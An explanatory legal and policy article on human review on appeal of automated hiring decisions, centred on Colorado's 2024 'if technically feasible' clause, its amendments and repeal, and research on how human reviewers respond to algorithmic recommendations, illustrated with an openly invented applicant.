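# Human review on appeal of automated employment decisions and the limit of technical feasibility

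## How hiring software scores applicants and what an appeal adds

Human review on appeal is a legal protection for people whom an employer has rejected with the help of software. The rejected person asks the employer to reconsider, and a person with the power to change the decision reviews it. Some laws and bills require this review only where it is "technically feasible", meaning that someone could carry it out with available technical means. It is open to dispute whether high cost, or an earlier choice of software that keeps poor records, can make a review infeasible. This question matters most when nobody can recover the data behind a score.

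Here, a hiring tool is software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends applicants or employees. Statutes use more formal terms. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have regulated "high-risk artificial intelligence systems" (Rice, Lamont and Francis, *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024), and its 2026 replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, refers to "automated decision-making technology", or ADMT. Both statutes distinguish the deployer, the organisation that uses the tool to decide about people (here usually the employer), from the developer, which makes or sells it. An adverse decision is one that denies or worsens a job, a promotion, pay or another employment opportunity. *Colorado's New AI Law*, by the law firm Venable, lists résumé scoring, interview recommendations and support for promotion or dismissal decisions among the uses the 2026 law may cover.

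### How many employers use hiring tools

Estimates of AI use in hiring differ by a factor of three, largely because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents. SHRM, the American association of human resources (HR) professionals, ran a survey in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 39 percent of organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27 percent used it in recruiting. (The report gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.) The share that use AI to score applicants is probably below 27 percent, because the common recruiting uses SHRM lists include writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews as well as screening and matching résumés. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60 percent used AI in HR, compared with 33 percent of those with fewer than 100. Since large employers attract more applications,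 an applicant is more likely to encounter an AI tool than the share of employers using one suggests.

Résumé-building companies report much higher numbers. Resume Genius surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members and found that 87 percent used AI in at least one part of recruitment and 58 percent used it to screen résumés. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports 73 percent use in hiring decisions, based on a March 2026 poll of 1,000 HR employees. Both polls surveyed people who do the hiring, and a yes may mean anything from a full scoring system to one recruiter regularly using AI. SHRM's figures are a better guide to how many organisations have adopted the software.

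The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered, so the finding cannot be used to estimate a national rate. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 percent automated rejections entirely. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) reports that 70 percent of employers in a 2025 survey by the Institute of Student Employers expected to increase their use of AI and automation in recruitment over five years.

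### From application to rejection

Applicants first provide data by uploading a CV, answering a chatbot's questions, playing games that test behaviour, or recording an interview, depending on the employer. Some employers start with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. A wrong answer ends the application without a score. The ICO's *Key findings* does not treat that outcome as a decision in the legal sense, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate.

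For everyone else, the software turns the material into features, which are numbers a model can use, such as how many of the advertised skills appear in the CV or how quickly the applicant reacted in a game. The inputs are the data about a person that the tool used, with the values those data had at the time.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) describes one such tool, made by pymetrics, which assesses applicants through online games. The paper uses pymetrics' records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on at least 50 current employees in the role, whose game results served as examples of success, and on a random selection of profiles from its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, in effect measuring how much the applicant played like the current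 employees. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend". On average, 41.8 percent of applications scored below 0.5. The company stored the game results and reused them if the same person applied for another position within 330 days, so games played in January could lead to a "do not recommend" in October.

Other tools give each candidate a suitability or "fit" score, which the ICO found to be a common output. The ICO describes recruiters setting weights for qualities that suit the role, such as being adaptable or resourceful, and algorithms scoring each candidate against them.

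The next step is to apply a cutoff, which can be a fixed score, like the 0.5 above, or depend on the number of interview places. In the second case, the cutoff is the score of the lowest-scoring applicant who gets an interview.

How much a recruiter then reviews depends on the number of applications. Positions in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average, and Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as rejection because nobody could read that many by hand. This assumption about what employers did seems fair at that volume, but it would fail for smaller pools. Earlier research they cite found that when fewer people applied, candidates in the bottom half of a ranking could still reach the shortlist 18 to 31 percent of the time.

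In one ICO case study, a manager uses a dashboard that marks each candidate red, amber or green and also contains their answers. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice reads the greens, opens some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. Most of the employers it spoke to had believed that their tools only supported decisions.

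Some candidates never reach the recruiter's screen. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose analysts search a commercial platform, TalentClue, with filters and keywords they choose. The platform returns a subset of profiles. Nobody records which candidates were excluded, which keywords the analyst used, or why some of the returned profiles were shortlisted and others weren't. A candidate excluded by the search has no score to contest.

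The rejected applicant then gets a message, which is often uninformative. Most of the privacy notices the ICO reviewed were too general for candidates to learn from them how the employer processed their information. Many employers did not realise they were making automated decisions, so they had not told anyone.

### Who holds the model, the data and the score

The employer makes the decision but often has little of what produced the score. With pymetrics, the client influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees would serve as examples; the developer built the model, ran it and passed on a recommendation. Different employers could share a model without the applicant knowing, and Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company. Barcelona Activa knew less about how its scores were produced, because TalentClue kept its matching method and the weights of its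 signals proprietary. Galdón-Clavell could not obtain them for the audit either. By contrast, the recruiters in the ICO's account set the weights themselves.

The chain can also involve more than two companies. One firm may supply the parser that extracts dates and job titles from a CV and another the ranking algorithm, while the employer sets the threshold. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, argue that no single participant can see enough to audit the whole system, even if all of them cooperate. Employers often receive only high-level summaries of a tool they cannot inspect, and developers see little of how customers use it. Job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed may hold applicant data that they have no obligation to share. The paper reviews literature and regulations and does not measure how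 common these problems are, but it helps explain how an HR manager can have an applicant's CV and score without being able to see how one led to the other.

### Dana's application

A made-up case will make this concrete. Dana, her employer and all the figures about them are inventions for illustration.

Dana is one of 400 applicants for a job, and the employer interviews the 40 with the highest scores. The cutoff is 74, the score of the fortieth-ranked applicant, and Dana scored 71. The hiring software calculated her score by multiplying four values by fixed weights and adding the results.

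| Component | Weight | Dana's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills match | 0.4 | 80 | 32 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 60 | 18 |
| Test result | 0.2 | 75 | 15 |
| Predicted tenure | 0.1 | 60 | 6 |
| **Score** | | | **71** |

Skills match compares Dana's CV with the job description. The experience value comes from the employment dates the software extracted from the CV, and the test result comes from an online exercise. Predicted tenure differs from these because it is the software's estimate of how long she would stay, which no document could prove right or wrong at the time.

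Dana missed by three points. Ten more points for experience would have closed the gap (0.3 × 10 = 3), as would thirty more for predicted tenure. A misread date on a CV could therefore decide whether she gets an interview. But the developer runs the model on its own servers, and the employer's screen shows only her total and rank, so the person who rejects her does not see the breakdown in the table above.

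### What an appeal adds to other protections

An appeal is a request that the employer reconsider an adverse decision. Laws on automated decisions tend to group appeals with other protections that are easy to mistake for appeals.

Human review on appeal most resembles human involvement before the decision. The ICO's test for such involvement is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A recruiter who reads Dana's CV alongside the score of 71 and then makes up her own mind would meet this test. In the UK, that involvement takes the decision outside the special rules on automated decisions, so the employer no longer owes the safeguards those rules require, including a later human review. Colorado's 2026 law, by contrast, covers a tool whose output is a more than trivial factor in the decision and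 affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring applicants. Dana therefore keeps her claim to a review even if a human makes the final decision, as long as the ranking shaped what that human did.

An opt-out also comes early, when Dana cannot know whether the tool's score would help or hurt her. She would ask the employer not to use the tool on her application at all, which would leave her with no score to appeal. Colorado's 2024 Act would have required deployers to tell people about their existing right, where it applied, to opt out of profiling for significant decisions under the state's privacy law. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that applicants do not know the consequences of opting out, which is a fair reason to hesitate.

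After the rejection, Dana may be entitled to an explanation. Under the 2024 Act, she would have received the principal reasons for the decision, including how much the system contributed to it, and the type and source of the data. The 2026 law requires a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role within 30 days, plus a way to request more information, such as the tool's version number and the categories and sources of personal data. Dana could learn from this that her employment history counted, but she might not learn that it counted as 60. She would still be rejected, however good the explanation was.

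The right to correction applies to the data. Suppose the parser dropped one of Dana's jobs and her experience value should have been 70. Correcting the record would not change her score of 71 until someone ran the tool again or made a new decision. In 2026, the Colorado General Assembly also excluded opinions, predictions and scores from the duty to correct, so Dana would not be able to have her predicted tenure of 60 corrected.

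Of these rights, only the appeal reopens the outcome. It works badly without the others, because Dana needs some explanation to know what to contest, and a reviewer who receives the same wrong employment dates will probably reach the same result. The forty interviews may also be over by the time her appeal is heard. An employer could answer an appeal by running the application through the software again, so statutes specify human review, an examination by a person with power to change the decision. That person may find that nobody can reconstruct the score, which means recovering the inputs, tool version and settings well enough to show how the software produced the 71.

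The best-known clause on this point was in Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which provided for human review on appeal where "technically feasible", as Rice and colleagues explain. The clause never took effect, because on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and reenacted the Act, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). From 1 January 2027, the new law requires deployers to offer meaningful human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase it does not define.

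## Colorado's 2024 clause: human review on appeal "if technically feasible"

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the state's AI Act, would have required an employer whose hiring tool contributed to an adverse decision to give the person a statement of reasons, an opportunity to correct wrong data, and an opportunity to appeal. A single clause, section 6-1-1703(4)(b)(III) of the Colorado Revised Statutes, covers the appeal, and most of the difficulty in interpreting it is working out how its parts fit together.

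| Words of the clause | Function |
|---|---|
| "an opportunity to appeal an adverse consequential decision" | What the employer must provide |
| "arising from the deployment of a high-risk artificial intelligence system" | The link to the hiring tool |
| "which appeal must, if technically feasible, allow for human review" | What the appeal must be like |
| "unless providing the opportunity for appeal is not in the best interest" of the person | An exception |
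| "any delay might pose a risk to the life or safety" of the person | An example of the exception |

### Who could appeal, and to whom

The Act gave the appeal to "consumers", which it defined as individuals who live in Colorado, including job applicants. The decision had to be "consequential", meaning that it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on the person's access to any of eight listed things, including employment and employment opportunities. The hiring tool also had to make the decision or be a "substantial factor" in it. Its output was a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could change the outcome.

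Dana's score easily meets that test, since her employer chose its 40 interviewees by rank alone. It would also do so if a recruiter had read her CV and rejected her partly because of the 71, because the Act included any prediction or recommendation used as a basis for the decision. An applicant therefore kept her right to appeal even if a human took part in the first decision, whereas in the UK she can lose it. A "kill question" about the right to work would probably have fallen outside the Act, because its definition of AI covered systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and a fixed yes-or-no rule doesn't do that.

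Dana would have appealed to her employer, as the deployer. The developer had no direct duty to her, but it had to give the employer the information needed to comply with the Act, except trade secrets. *Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Betts, Ochs and Bell, 2024), a guide for employers, describes a "narrow exemption" for those with fewer than fifty employees. The exemption lifted the duties to run a risk-management programme, assess the tool's impact and publish a statement on a website, but not the duty to offer an appeal.

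The clause sets no deadline for filing or deciding an appeal, requires no training or seniority of the reviewer, and lists no remedies. Dana could not have sued over a refused appeal, because only the attorney general could enforce the Act. Betts and colleagues saw some ambiguity because a violation also counted as a deceptive trade practice, and Colorado's consumer protection law lets individuals sue over those. But the Act expressly stated that it did not provide the basis for a private right of action, which seems to rule out a suit by her.

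### What "if technically feasible" modifies

The condition appears between "must" and "allow", inside the description of the appeal. On the natural reading, then, the employer must provide an appeal even if human review isn't technically feasible, and the appeal must include human review if it is.

The rest of the clause supports this reading. For the exception, only a few words later, the drafters used the phrase "providing the opportunity for appeal" to cover the appeal itself. They could have used the same phrase for infeasibility.

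The rival reading treats an appeal and human review as the same thing, so an employer that cannot feasibly provide a reviewer owes no appeal. Some summaries of the Act suggest this reading. Rice and colleagues at one point list the right as "appeal for human review, if feasible", though their fuller account attaches feasibility to the human review alone. The bill summary on Plural Policy's legislative tracking page, *SB24 205* (2024), describes an opportunity to appeal "via human review if technically feasible", which fits either reading.

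A better argument for the rival reading is that an appeal no person considers looks like an empty procedure, and legislatures do not usually set out to create those. But I think this generalization is too weak to support a reading that has to move the condition to a different place in the sentence.

The natural reading is clearly the better one. The purpose argument also supports it, because the rival reading would free an employer from every appeal if the employer had bought a tool whose workings nobody could check.

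The best-interest exception has a similar ambiguity. It makes more sense to read it as removing the whole appeal, since its words are about providing the appeal. But its position suggests that it qualifies the human review, and Rice and colleagues read it that way. On their reading, an employer facing an emergency in which an appeal would harm someone would still have to run the appeal without a human reviewer.

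The exception for appeals that are not in the applicant's best interest would rarely have mattered in hiring. The Act's example, a delay that endangers life, fits health care, which is also one of the eight areas the Act covers, but waiting for an answer puts a rejected job applicant in no more danger. An employer might argue that an appeal over a filled job only raises false hopes, but a useless appeal is not necessarily against the applicant's interest. The Act did not say who should judge that interest, though the applicant can do so better than the employer can.

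The Colorado General Assembly defined twelve terms at the start of the Act, from "algorithmic discrimination" to "trade secret", but did not define "technically feasible", "appeal", "human review" or "adverse". Elsewhere the Act required developers to supply certain documents "to the extent feasible", without "technically", and did not explain the difference. This left room for the dispute over whether cost or a past choice of software could make human review technically infeasible.

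The Act also did not specify who had the burden of proving whether human review was technically feasible. An employer relying on an exemption in section 6-1-1705 had to show that it qualified, but the feasibility condition was in section 6-1-1703, which had no such rule. The attorney general could have filled these gaps by using the power to make rules implementing the Act.

### An appeal without a human

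If the natural reading is right, Dana's employer might have owed her an appeal without human review. The Act did not describe such an appeal, but its most obvious form is a re-run of the scoring calculation. Suppose again that the software dropped one of her jobs and her experience value should be 70. A re-run on the corrected inputs gives 32 + 21 + 15 + 6 = 74, which ties her with the fortieth applicant. Without the correction, the re-run gives 71 again.

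An employer could also have a different tool score the same CV, or have software compare the extracted dates with the original document. Any of these checks might catch a data error, but none would let Dana argue that predicted tenure is a poor reason to refuse someone an interview, or that a gap in her employment has a good explanation.

A re-run also needs the original inputs, and missing inputs are a likely reason for an employer to claim that human review is infeasible. If nobody kept Dana's four values, the employer cannot repeat the calculation, but a manager can still read her CV. It is hard to think of a case in which software could decide an appeal and a human could not, unless volume counts as a technical obstacle. Perhaps the drafters expected human review to be feasible almost always and added the condition as a precaution. They may equally have given little thought to appeals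 without human review.

### Virginia's narrower version

Rice and colleagues trace the framework of Colorado's Act to Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, which did not become law. Virginia's legislature then passed a related bill, HB 2094, formally the *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act*, in early 2025. Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmakers Pass AI Discrimination Law*, a law firm's note for employers, describes the duty in that bill as an appeals process "with human review where feasible". That description matches the natural reading of Colorado's clause, which is that deployers must always offer an appeal but must include human review only if it is feasible. Neither the Virginia bill's definitions nor Colorado's explain feasibility.

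Feasibility would have mattered for far fewer applicants. According to WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* (2025), the rights to correct and appeal arose when the adverse decision rested on information that the deployer had not obtained directly from the person. Dana supplied her own CV and took the test herself. Her employer could have said that all the information came from her, including the material behind the tenure prediction, so she might have had no right to appeal. An applicant scored on data from a broker would have had a stronger claim to one.

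Virginia's bill also applied only if the tool's output was the "principal basis" of the decision, which the bill defined as use without human involvement or without meaningful consideration by a human. It would therefore not have covered a decision in which a recruiter seriously weighed the score against the CV. Whether the bill covered applicants was also unclear, because it excluded people acting in an employment context from its definition of "consumer" but listed "access to employment" among the decisions it covered. The law firm Ogletree concluded that applicants were "ostensibly covered" on a strict reading.

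The governor vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025, and the House sustained the veto on 2 April (Plural Policy, 2025). The bill would have taken effect on 1 July 2026.

### Colorado's 2025 amendment bill

Betts and colleagues note that Governor Polis signed Colorado's Act hoping and expecting that it would be amended before it took effect. Senator Robert Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the Act, introduced the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025). The bill would have kept the words "if technically feasible", removed the best-interest exception, and narrowed the appeal itself.

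The bill excluded two kinds of decision. In a "competitive decision", a favourable decision for one person "necessarily entails an adverse decision" for another, and the bill's example is a job with no remaining openings. A "time-limited decision" concerns an opportunity whose end date was set before the decision-making began.

Even outside those exclusions, the rewritten clause, in the copy headed *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, would have allowed appeals only of decisions that were adverse because of incorrect personal data or unlawful information or inferences. Dana could have appealed over her missing job if she found out about it, but not over the tenure prediction unless the inference was unlawful. Lost records would therefore have been a problem for her before any reviewer became involved, since she could hardly point to a wrong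 input that nobody could find.

Other changes would have removed many appeals entirely:

- The correction and appeal rights would have applied only where the employer used the tool's output without meaningful human involvement, much as in Virginia.
- Employers with fewer than 500 employees could have escaped both rights at first, if they met conditions on how they used the tool. The threshold would have fallen to 250 in April 2028 and 100 in April 2029.
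- A separate exemption covered tools that employers used solely to recruit or hire external candidates. An employer that met similar conditions would have owed them no reasons, correction or appeal under the Act's adverse-decision rules. The summary of the introduced bill confines this exemption to employers below a certain size, but the paragraph itself, in the other copy, sets no limit.

Dana is an external candidate, so the hiring exemption alone could have ended her claim. The exclusion of competitive decisions would then have mattered mainly for promotions and for employers that did not meet the exemption's conditions.

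One provision of the bill, which did not become law, was stricter than the 2024 Act. It would have barred an employer from using a high-risk system for a consequential decision if the employer could not provide accurate notices, including the reasons for an adverse decision. A covered employer that could not explain how its tool contributed to such decisions would have had to stop using it for them.

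### When someone else has the job

The proposal to exclude competitive decisions raised a problem that the 2024 clause had ignored. Hiring usually means choosing one applicant over others, so by the time Dana appeals, the employer may have promised the job to someone else, who did nothing wrong and may have resigned from another post. Dana's employer also rejected 360 of its 400 applicants at the first stage. If all of them appealed and each review took twenty minutes, the reviews would take 120 hours, and an employer could reasonably ask what purpose they served if the vacancy no longer existed.

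Still, the definition was harder to apply than its example suggests. Dana lost an interview while the job was still open. If the employer will interview only forty people, choosing the fortieth applicant does entail rejecting Dana. But an employer can usually interview a forty-first person, so the one outcome does not *necessarily* entail the other. The answer would also depend on the software. A tool with a fixed cutoff, like the pymetrics model, can recommend everyone or no one, so one applicant's passing does not cause another to fail.

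The bill also did not say whether a decision became competitive once the employer filled the job. If so, an employer could have defeated pending appeals by hiring quickly. An employer might similarly have argued that a closing date in the job advertisement was enough to rule out appeals under the time-limited exclusion.

The 2024 clause contained neither exclusion, so as written it would have let Dana appeal after the job had been filled. The clause did not require the employer to keep the post open, remove the successful candidate or create a second job. The outcome she could realistically hope for depended on when the reviewer reached her case.

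While interviews were still under way, the employer could add her to the list. That outcome is the most valuable and the easiest to provide, which is a good reason to decide appeals quickly. After the job was filled, a reviewer who found that she should have been interviewed could put her forward for the next similar vacancy, or let her skip the automated screening when she applied again.

Correcting the record matters most when a tool keeps its data. A tool that stored Dana's wrong employment dates and reused them, as pymetrics did with game results, could reject her repeatedly for one mistake. The 2024 Act gave her a right to correct the data without an appeal. An appeal would have added a person to check whether the mistake had changed the result.

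These gains are modest, and the Act guaranteed only the correction. An employer could have agreed on appeal that the score was wrong and offered only an apology. But the exclusion would have ruled out the useful outcomes along with the impossible one. A rule that kept the appeal but barred it from displacing a successful candidate would have met most of the employer's concern.

Decisions about existing employees are often easier to correct fully on appeal. An employer can correct one employee's pay without taking anything from a colleague, but a promotion to a single vacant post raises the same problem as Dana's application.

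### The repeal

Rodriguez and Titone tried again at a special session later in 2025. The committee version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) would have replaced the 2024 provisions with a "Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act" that did not provide for appeals. Instead, an employer would have had to list the twenty personal characteristics that most influenced the output, or all of them if there were fewer, within 30 days of using the system. People could also have seen what the system had predicted or inferred about them and challenged inaccurate data. Dana could not have asked anyone to reconsider the rejection, but she would probably have learned that the software put her predicted tenure at 60, which the 2024 Act did not promise.

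The legislature did not adopt that version. It kept the 2024 text and moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes the repeal, which Polis signed less than seven weeks before the clause was due to apply. The replacement law has no exception for competitive or time-limited decisions.

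## What a human reviewer is asked to review

Colorado's 2024 clause called for "human review" but left open what the human should review. The phrase could cover at least three tasks. A reviewer could check that the hiring tool worked as its developer designed it, correct the inputs and re-run the tool, or ignore the score and make a fresh decision from the application, which lawyers call de novo review. An employer could do any one of these and truthfully tell Dana that a human had reviewed her case, although she might win under one and lose under another. (The 2026 law does define meaningful human review.)

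### Three reviews of one application

Suppose Dana's reviewer only checks the tool. The reviewer repeats the calculation on the four stored values and gets 71 again, which is below the cutoff of 74, so the rejection stands.

Now suppose Dana sends proof that the software missed two of her jobs, and that her experience value should be 80 instead of 60. The reviewer corrects the value and re-runs the tool, which gives 32 + 24 + 15 + 6 = 77. She is now three points above the cutoff and should get an interview.

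A reviewer making a fresh decision would read Dana's CV and test answers alongside the requirements of the job, without calculating anything or looking at the 71. They would then decide whether to interview her, and could still decide not to.

| Task | What the reviewer needs | Errors the reviewer can catch | Errors the reviewer will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the tool | Stored inputs, weights, cutoff and tool version | Wrong model version, faulty arithmetic, another applicant's score under Dana's name | A misread CV, a badly chosen criterion |
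| Correction and re-run | Stored inputs, a working copy of the original version, proof of the right values | Wrong or missing facts in the inputs | Poor predictions, badly chosen weights, relevant facts the tool never measured |
| Fresh decision | The application, the job's requirements, some idea of the standard other applicants met | Most errors that affected Dana, including a badly chosen criterion | Faults in the tool that affect other people, the reviewer's own mistakes and prejudices |

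A re-run involves more than redoing the sum. Dana's documents show two jobs, not an experience value of 80, and normally only the software can convert the jobs into that number. If the developer has updated the model since the rejection, the result of a re-run on the new version will reflect both the correction and the update.

The cutoff of 74 may also be wrong, because it is the fortieth applicant's score and software that missed jobs on Dana's CV probably missed some on other people's. A full correction would require re-running all 400 applications. An employer that corrects only the scores of people who appeal gives them a small advantage over those who don't. That seems tolerable, since the alternative is to leave a known error in place, but a reviewer who finds such a fault should report it to someone who can fix it for everyone.

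A fresh decision avoids these problems because the reviewer doesn't need the stored inputs, which the employer may have lost. The reviewer would see the two jobs on the CV even if nobody knew the software had missed them, and would not have to give predicted tenure any weight. It is harder to know what standard to apply, because the forty interviewees were chosen by score and a reviewer who reads only Dana's application can't tell whether it is better than the fortieth. Reading six applications from around the cutoff would give the reviewer a fair idea, but at twenty minutes each that takes two hours.

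The kind of review Dana needs depends on what went wrong. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, filed in October 2026 on the draft rules for Colorado's new law. In Thornhill's example, an employer rejects an applicant whose record shows four months of relevant experience when the criterion is twelve. The applicant might dispute the record, the way the employer applied the criterion, or the inference it drew from the shortfall. A correction fixes a wrong record and a check catches a misapplied criterion, but only a fresh decision reconsiders the inference. Applicants often won't know which went wrong, so an employer that can offer only one kind of review should probably choose the fresh decision.

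### What makes a review more than a formality

The manager in the ICO's case study, who glanced at the red-rated candidates before rejecting them, was in some sense a human reviewer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents and found seven that required "meaningful" human input to rule out such cursory review. None defined "meaningful" precisely. Between them, they suggested that reviewers should have the competence and authority to disagree with the tool, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information for themselves.

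The reviewer most needs the power to change the result, because without it nothing else they do can help Dana. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot prevent it. An HR assistant is in that position if they discover that Dana should have scored 77 but cannot add a forty-first interview.

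Reviewers may also not use their formal authority. After an experiment on hiring and lending, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 13 HR and banking professionals (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The participants saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first.

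This is a good reason to want some independence from the first decision. Dana's reviewer should not be the recruiter who rejected her, and preferably should not report to that recruiter. A company with one HR manager might have to ask the owner or a department head. But the first decision may have come from a ranking, and then the reviewer also needs to be independent of the ranking. Assigning the case to someone else does not achieve that if the 71 is at the top of the file.

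The information a reviewer needs depends on the task. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of policy submissions, notes that existing complaint and review processes were developed to catch human errors and biases, and asks whether a reviewer could rely on the information that went into an algorithmic decision. A reviewer who is checking the tool must have the information it used. For a fresh decision, the original CV is safer, because the extracted values may contain the error Dana is complaining about.

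The expertise a reviewer needs also depends on the task. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) includes the operator's expertise among its recommendations. Someone checking the tool has to understand models and version records, while someone making a fresh decision has to know the job, and in many companies these will be different people.

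Reviewers also need enough time. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, treats a nominal human in the loop as weak evidence of a safeguard unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system. Dana's employer would need 120 hours to review all 360 rejections. Allowing two minutes for each would cut the total to 12 hours, but hardly anyone would get a useful review.

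An outsider cannot observe most of these conditions, so Thornhill asks Colorado to require records made at the time of the review that show what the reviewer considered. A note that the reviewer read the CV, found two jobs missing from the extracted data and compared Dana with six others would be reasonable evidence of a real review, while a timestamp and the word "upheld" would not.

### Reviewers who see the recommendation first

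Most of the experimental evidence concerns people who saw a tool's recommendation before making the original decision. It is relevant to appeals because a reviewer who opens Dana's file and sees her score is under a similar influence.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a résumé-screening experiment with US participants recruited through Prolific, an online panel. The analysis covered 1,526 screening decisions by 528 people. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic (depending on the participant's group), and the fifth was an unqualified decoy. The first scenario had no AI recommendations. The other three had simulated recommendations, which were neutral between the racial groups in one scenario, moderately biased in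 another and severely biased in the third.

Participants did not significantly favour either group when they saw no recommendations or neutral ones, but they followed the bias when the recommendations were biased. The researchers set the moderate level of bias by measuring how three real language models ranked résumés. For high-status jobs, the moderately biased recommendations favoured White candidates about 74 percent of the time, and participants chose mostly White candidates 75 percent of the time. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other, and participants choosing for high-status jobs sided with the favoured group about 90 percent of the time.

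Distrusting the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. When the AI was severely biased against White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates. Hiring experience made no significant difference.

These participants had little reason to disagree with the AI in any single scenario. Wilson and colleagues deliberately used résumés from four similarly qualified candidates, so the recommendation worked as a tiebreaker, and following it didn't mean passing over a clearly better candidate. A recruiter might be more willing to reject the AI's recommendation if one candidate were obviously stronger. But applicants close to a cutoff are also nearly tied, and someone who missed by three points has an obvious reason to appeal. The result therefore seems quite relevant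 to Dana, although online participants with no job to fill may take less care than an HR manager would.

For their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people working in HR or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a simple task, such as adding up numbers for five minutes. HR participants earned more if the person they hired had added up more sums correctly.

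About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference, and participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. When deciding alone, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. In the Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

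Unlike the Washington participants, the European professionals mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. One likely explanation is that they had other grounds for choosing. They had just stated their own preferences about age, education and so on, and could see differences between the applicants in each pair, whereas the Washington participants were choosing among near-equals.

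In the two experiments, the professionals often overrode the AI, but no more often when it was discriminating. A high reversal rate therefore would not show Dana that an employer's reviewers were catching errors, since they might be replacing good decisions with their own preferences. The participants asked for better guidance on when to override.

Evidence from Denmark is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs handled by recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, a recruiter could look at a list of AI-recommended candidates or skip it and search the CV database directly. Recruiters working alone produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves,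 and more deliberation was associated with fairer results.

The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often according to how hard the job looked, so the comparison was not randomised. Fairness between genders is also different from accuracy about individuals. Still, these recruiters had much of what a good reviewer needs. They knew the work, had the final say over whom to contact, and viewed an average of 106 CVs per job, with names, photos and gender hidden. Most importantly, they could look for people the AI had left out. Dana's reviewer would be in a comparable position if they could read her whole application, and in a much worse one if the employer's screen showed only her total and rank.

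### Green's critique of human oversight

Green argues that human oversight requirements can do harm even when they are well meant. Lawmakers who worry that a tool is inaccurate or inflexible permit it on condition that a human oversees it. But most of the research Green reviews suggests that people cannot do this reliably. They accept bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations can make them trust a recommendation even when it is wrong. The condition then creates a false sense of security, and organisations adopt tools they should have improved or rejected.

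Human review also shifts blame to the people who use the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the officers who had used the system. Green thinks the chief and the companies bore more of the responsibility because they had chosen to use and sell a tool with known weaknesses.

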